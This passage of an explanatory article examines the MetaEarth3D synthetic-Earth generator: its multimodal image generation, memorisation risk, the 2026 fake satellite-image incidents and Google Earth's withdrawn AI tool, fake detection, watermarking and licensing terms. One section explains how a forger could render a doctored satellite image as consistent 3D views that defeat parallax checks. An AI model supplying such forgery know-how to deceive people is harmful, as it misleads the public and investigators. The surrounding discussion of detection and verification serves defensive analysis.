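The network learns the direction from the image towards the noise, and generation follows that direction backwards. Each image has its own noise level t, from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise). To translate a colour photograph into a radar image, the model can keep the photograph at t = 0 and start the radar image at t = 1. If both start at t = 1, it generates a new matching pair. Yu and colleagues report that the model can also generate combinations of image types that never appeared together in its training data.

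Such pairs could help train software that combines satellite sensors, but they wouldn't fill all the gaps in MetaEarth3D. Near-infrared images mostly show reflected sunlight, so they can't show a warm engine the way a thermal camera does. A radar image depends strongly on the direction of the beam, and a tall building appears to lean towards the sensor. A single overhead radar image laid on a mesh would therefore be wrong as soon as the virtual drone flew around to the other side.

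## False geography, restricted map data and access to the model

Governments often restrict detailed geographic data for security or privacy reasons, which leaves researchers with less data for training models. *MetaEarth3D* suggests that invented landscapes could serve as a "secure, unclassified surrogate". The paper acknowledges that people could use the model to make misleading geographic information. It mentions provenance tracking (recording where a picture or 3D model came from) and 3D watermarks as safeguards, but leaves them to future research.

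### What a scene reveals about a real place

A scene generated from text doesn't reveal a real location unless the networks have memorised one. But many of the team's example scenes start from real satellite images at 64 metres per pixel, and anyone could match their coastlines and river bends to a public map. A runway 3 kilometres long and 60 metres wide would appear as a line 47 pixels long and about one pixel wide, so a large airfield might be recognisable too.

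This reveals very little, because the European Union already publishes free Sentinel-2 satellite images of most of the world's land at 10 metres per pixel. Sensitive details, such as the vehicles parked at a base, are usually smaller than that, and the refinement network generates fictional ones.

A sharper input removes that protection. If someone skipped the refinement stage and supplied a real 1-metre image of a naval base, the result would show the real base from above, with estimated heights and invented walls. Anyone who relies on MetaEarth3D for secrecy therefore has to limit the resolution of the input.

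The generated scenes may also be poor substitutes for restricted data. The networks learned from public images, so they may not accurately depict places that look unlike anything in those images. The team could add restricted images to the training set, but the model might then leak them.

### Could the networks reproduce training images?

Diffusion models can memorise and often replicate training images, as Shah, Kalavasis and colleagues (2025) note in *Does Generation Require Memorization?* Changing the captions may make this less likely, but memorisation can still occur under other conditions, according to *Redistribute Ensemble Training for Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2025). Both papers are about image generators in general, not satellite models.

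The Beihang team writes that MetaEarth3D "goes beyond simple memorization" but reports no test of this. Its other results can't show whether the claim is true, since a model that returned its training photographs would get an excellent FID.

The text-to-image network is too small to have memorised all its training images. It has roughly 160 to 260 parameters for each satellite image in the training set, depending on which of the paper's two image counts is right, while Stable Diffusion's compressed version of one such image contains 4,096 numbers. But the network could have memorised a small share of the images, since 10,000 compressed images would need only about 41 million numbers, equal to 3% of its parameters.

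A more specific risk is that the refinement network might reproduce real buildings instead of inventing new ones if a user supplies a coarse image of a place in its training set.

The team could test this by sharpening coarse images of 1,000 training locations and 1,000 similar locations the network has never seen, then comparing the results with real sharp images. An average error of 30 brightness levels for both groups would be reassuring, but 12 for the training locations and 30 for the others would be strong evidence of memorisation.

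The stakes are fairly low for the current model because its training images were already available online, but they would be much higher for a version trained on restricted images. As one remedy, *Redistribute Ensemble Training for Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models* proposes splitting the data among several networks and combining them into a final model that learns less directly from any single image.

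### Fake satellite images in 2026

Early in the US-Israeli war with Iran, fake satellite images of a damaged American base in Bahrain appeared in Iranian media. According to NPR's *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026), whoever made them seems to have used Google Earth images and Google's AI. Real satellite images later showed that the base was damaged, but not in the way the fakes showed. Correcting such a fake is awkward because readers who learn that it is false may conclude that nothing happened.

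A less serious case was a viral picture of decoy planes painted on the ground. *Spotting Fake Satellite Imagery* (2026), from the map company Soar Atlas, identifies it as AI-generated.

On 30 July 2026, Google added an image generator to Google Earth that let users zoom in on a place and type what they wanted to see there. The researcher Henk van Ess told NPR that the tool had refused none of his requests, which included a nuclear plant in Iran and a bomb crater at a hospital in Gaza. NPR's test produced an image of a flooded US Capitol. Matt Korda, who wrote the Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026), generated a fake Russian missile silo beside a real one.

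Google withdrew the tool the next day. Schenck (2026) reports in *Google Earth slams the brakes on Gemini image generation* that the company plans to bring it back with stricter safeguards. According to IT之家, Google said none of the generated pictures entered the public map. The July pictures were mostly demonstrations by people worried about the tool, so they show that such fakes are easy to make but don't show how often they deceive anyone.

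Fakes can also give people an excuse to reject real evidence. Jake Godin of the investigative group Bellingcat told NPR that governments will now be more likely to dismiss genuine satellite images as fake.

None of these reports connects MetaEarth3D to an incident. The model would also be poorly suited to making most of these fakes, which change only one thing in a real picture. A quick comparison with Google Earth would expose a fake Manhattan, because nearly every building would be invented. A remote area with few public images would be easier to fake.

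Honest mistakes may be at least as likely as deliberate deception. If a developer generated a scene from a coarse image of Lyon and labelled it "Lyon", users would see the right rivers and could easily assume the buildings were real too.

### What a 3D model adds to a fake

A forger could use an image editor to add a missile silo to a real 1-metre satellite image, then use MetaEarth3D's height and wall networks to turn the result into a 3D scene. They could then render an overhead picture, a drone video and a view from a nearby hill, with the silo in the same place in all three.

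Views rendered from a 3D mesh would defeat some checks that expose a flat fake, because they automatically show nearby objects shifting more than distant ones when the camera moves. If a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels moves 100 metres sideways, a tower 500 metres away should shift by 200 pixels in the picture, and a hill 2 kilometres away by only 50. Panning across a flat picture shifts both by the same amount.

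Three matching views of one mesh are no better as evidence than a single view, because they all come from the same source. An investigator still needs an image from another source. Soar Atlas advises readers to look for the name of the satellite company, such as Airbus or Planet, but a forger can copy a name. It's safer to check the company's own archive or order a new image of the site.

Faults in the mesh can also reveal a fake. An investigator could look for buildings whose heights don't match their shadows, misaligned windows and cars that never move, though a short, blurry video could hide most of these signs.

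### How well can software detect fakes?

*Deepfake Geography* (Yerzhanuly, 2025) reports that a vision transformer, a network that can compare distant parts of an image, correctly classified 95.11% of test images as real or fake. An older type of network classified 87.02% correctly and sometimes mistook real deserts and cloudy oceans for fakes.

Even 95% accuracy would be too low for screening large archives. Suppose 100 of 100,000 images are fake, and the software is right 95% of the time for both real and fake images. It would catch 95 fakes but also flag 4,995 real images, so fewer than 2% of its warnings would be correct. The software could still help an investigator who already has reason to doubt a particular picture.

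The test was also fairly easy. The fakes came from StyleGAN2 and CycleGAN, two generators older than today's diffusion models, and Yerzhanuly took the training and test images from the same two collections. In *GDD* (Arndt, Dias and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States describe a harder benchmark. It has 8,500 real images and 9,910 fakes, including entirely synthetic images from eight generators and real pictures with added or copied objects. One part tests detectors on generators and sources of real images that weren't in their training data.

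Arndt and colleagues found that detectors trained on existing large collections did much worse on the team's new benchmark because they had learned the quirks of particular datasets. Training on the smaller but more varied new set gave better results on other collections. The benchmark's eight generators include DiffusionSat but not MetaEarth3D.

A tiny detector can work well when researchers know which generator they are looking for. *TerraDiT* (2026) describes one with a single convolution layer, trained separately for each generator and test set. It scored between 92.94 and 98.86 on satellite images from SDXL, a general-purpose image generator. Such a simple network probably relies on faint pixel patterns, which resizing or compression might erase.

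A similar detector might well recognise MetaEarth3D's overhead images if the detector's developers could get enough examples. It would need separate tests on slanted views from a game engine, because rendering stretches and smooths the pixels.

### Watermarks and records of origin

Every picture from Google's withdrawn tool carried SynthID, an invisible watermark. Google said that anyone in doubt could check a picture with its Gemini app or Lens search tool. The Federation of American Scientists reports that researchers quickly disproved this claim, and argues that casual viewers wouldn't bother to check. Automatic checks by social networks would reach far more people.

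A 3D scene is harder to watermark because the mark has to survive in pictures taken from any angle. A pattern hidden in the shape of the mesh, for example by moving its corners by a centimetre, could identify a copied 3D file. But if each pixel of a drone picture covers 10 centimetres, the shift is only a tenth of a pixel, and the mark would almost certainly be lost in a screenshot. A pattern in the textures is more likely to survive, though it would have to withstand stretching, changes of lighting and video compression.

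The MetaEarth3D paper describes no watermark in the current system. If one were added as a separate step, anyone running the software on their own computer could remove that step. Training the networks to produce watermarked textures would make removal harder.

Records of origin may be more useful for genuine images. A satellite company could attach a digital signature to each image it releases, and any later edit would make the signature invalid. A screenshot wouldn't carry the signature, so a missing signature wouldn't prove that an image is fake. But a news organisation could insist on the signed original before publishing.

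### Access to the code, weights and data

The April paper offers the source code "upon reasonable request", so the team can decide who gets it. The offer doesn't mention the trained weights. *MetaEarth3D*'s project page has no download link for code, weights or data, and DeepTech深科技's September report links only to the paper and that page. There is no sign of a public release since then.

An outside group with only the code would have to retrain the four networks. Most of the data is public, but the group would have to capture the façade pictures itself. This would slow down a casual forger but not a well-funded organisation.

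Keeping the weights private also prevents outsiders from testing for memorisation or measuring height errors, and developers of detection software have no examples to work from. The team could help by publishing several thousand generated images and scenes without releasing the model.

### Google's rules for the training images

The team captured its façade pictures in Google Earth Studio. According to the tool's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Google allows research use with proper attribution but offers no commercial licence. It also refers users to two longer documents, neither of which mentions machine learning.

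Several of the rules could still apply. Google's permission guidelines forbid using Earth Studio output "to reconstruct 3D models or create similar content". The additional terms for Google Earth, which Google (2025) last changed in June 2025, prohibit mass downloads. They also prohibit using any part of Google Earth with other companies' products for autonomous vehicle control.

A system that learns façades from Google's 3D cities and then generates new 3D cities seems close to "similar content". But Google built Earth Studio to export series of frames, and it explicitly welcomes research in its guidelines. The terms also allow copying that copyright law permits, such as fair use. The rule on autonomous vehicles might apply if a company trained drones on the generated scenes, but it's unclear whether an invented wall counts as part of Google Earth. The case for counting it would be stronger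 if the model had memorised and copied a real façade.

The satellite images raise similar questions, because many of the pictures in the group's Git-10M dataset come from Google Earth. The dataset is publicly downloadable, and the 2025 terms forbid redistributing any part of Google Earth. The group may have had permission or collected the images under earlier terms.

Google's terms are much clearer for Google Maps Platform, which lets developers put maps in their own apps. Those terms prohibit using the platform's content "to train, test, validate or fine-tune" AI models, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms. That rule covers the platform's customers, so it doesn't settle what Earth Studio users may do.

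### Civil and military uses

*MetaEarth3D* names advanced air mobility (such as air taxis and delivery drones), autonomous aerospace navigation and disaster management as fields that need large virtual environments. DeepTech深科技 adds driverless vehicles. Neither mentions a military use, but software that can estimate distances and roof heights from the air would also be useful to armed forces.

The invented buildings limit the scenes' usefulness to both civil and military users. A rescue team planning a route through a flooded district needs to know which streets and bridges exist, and so does an army planning an operation there.
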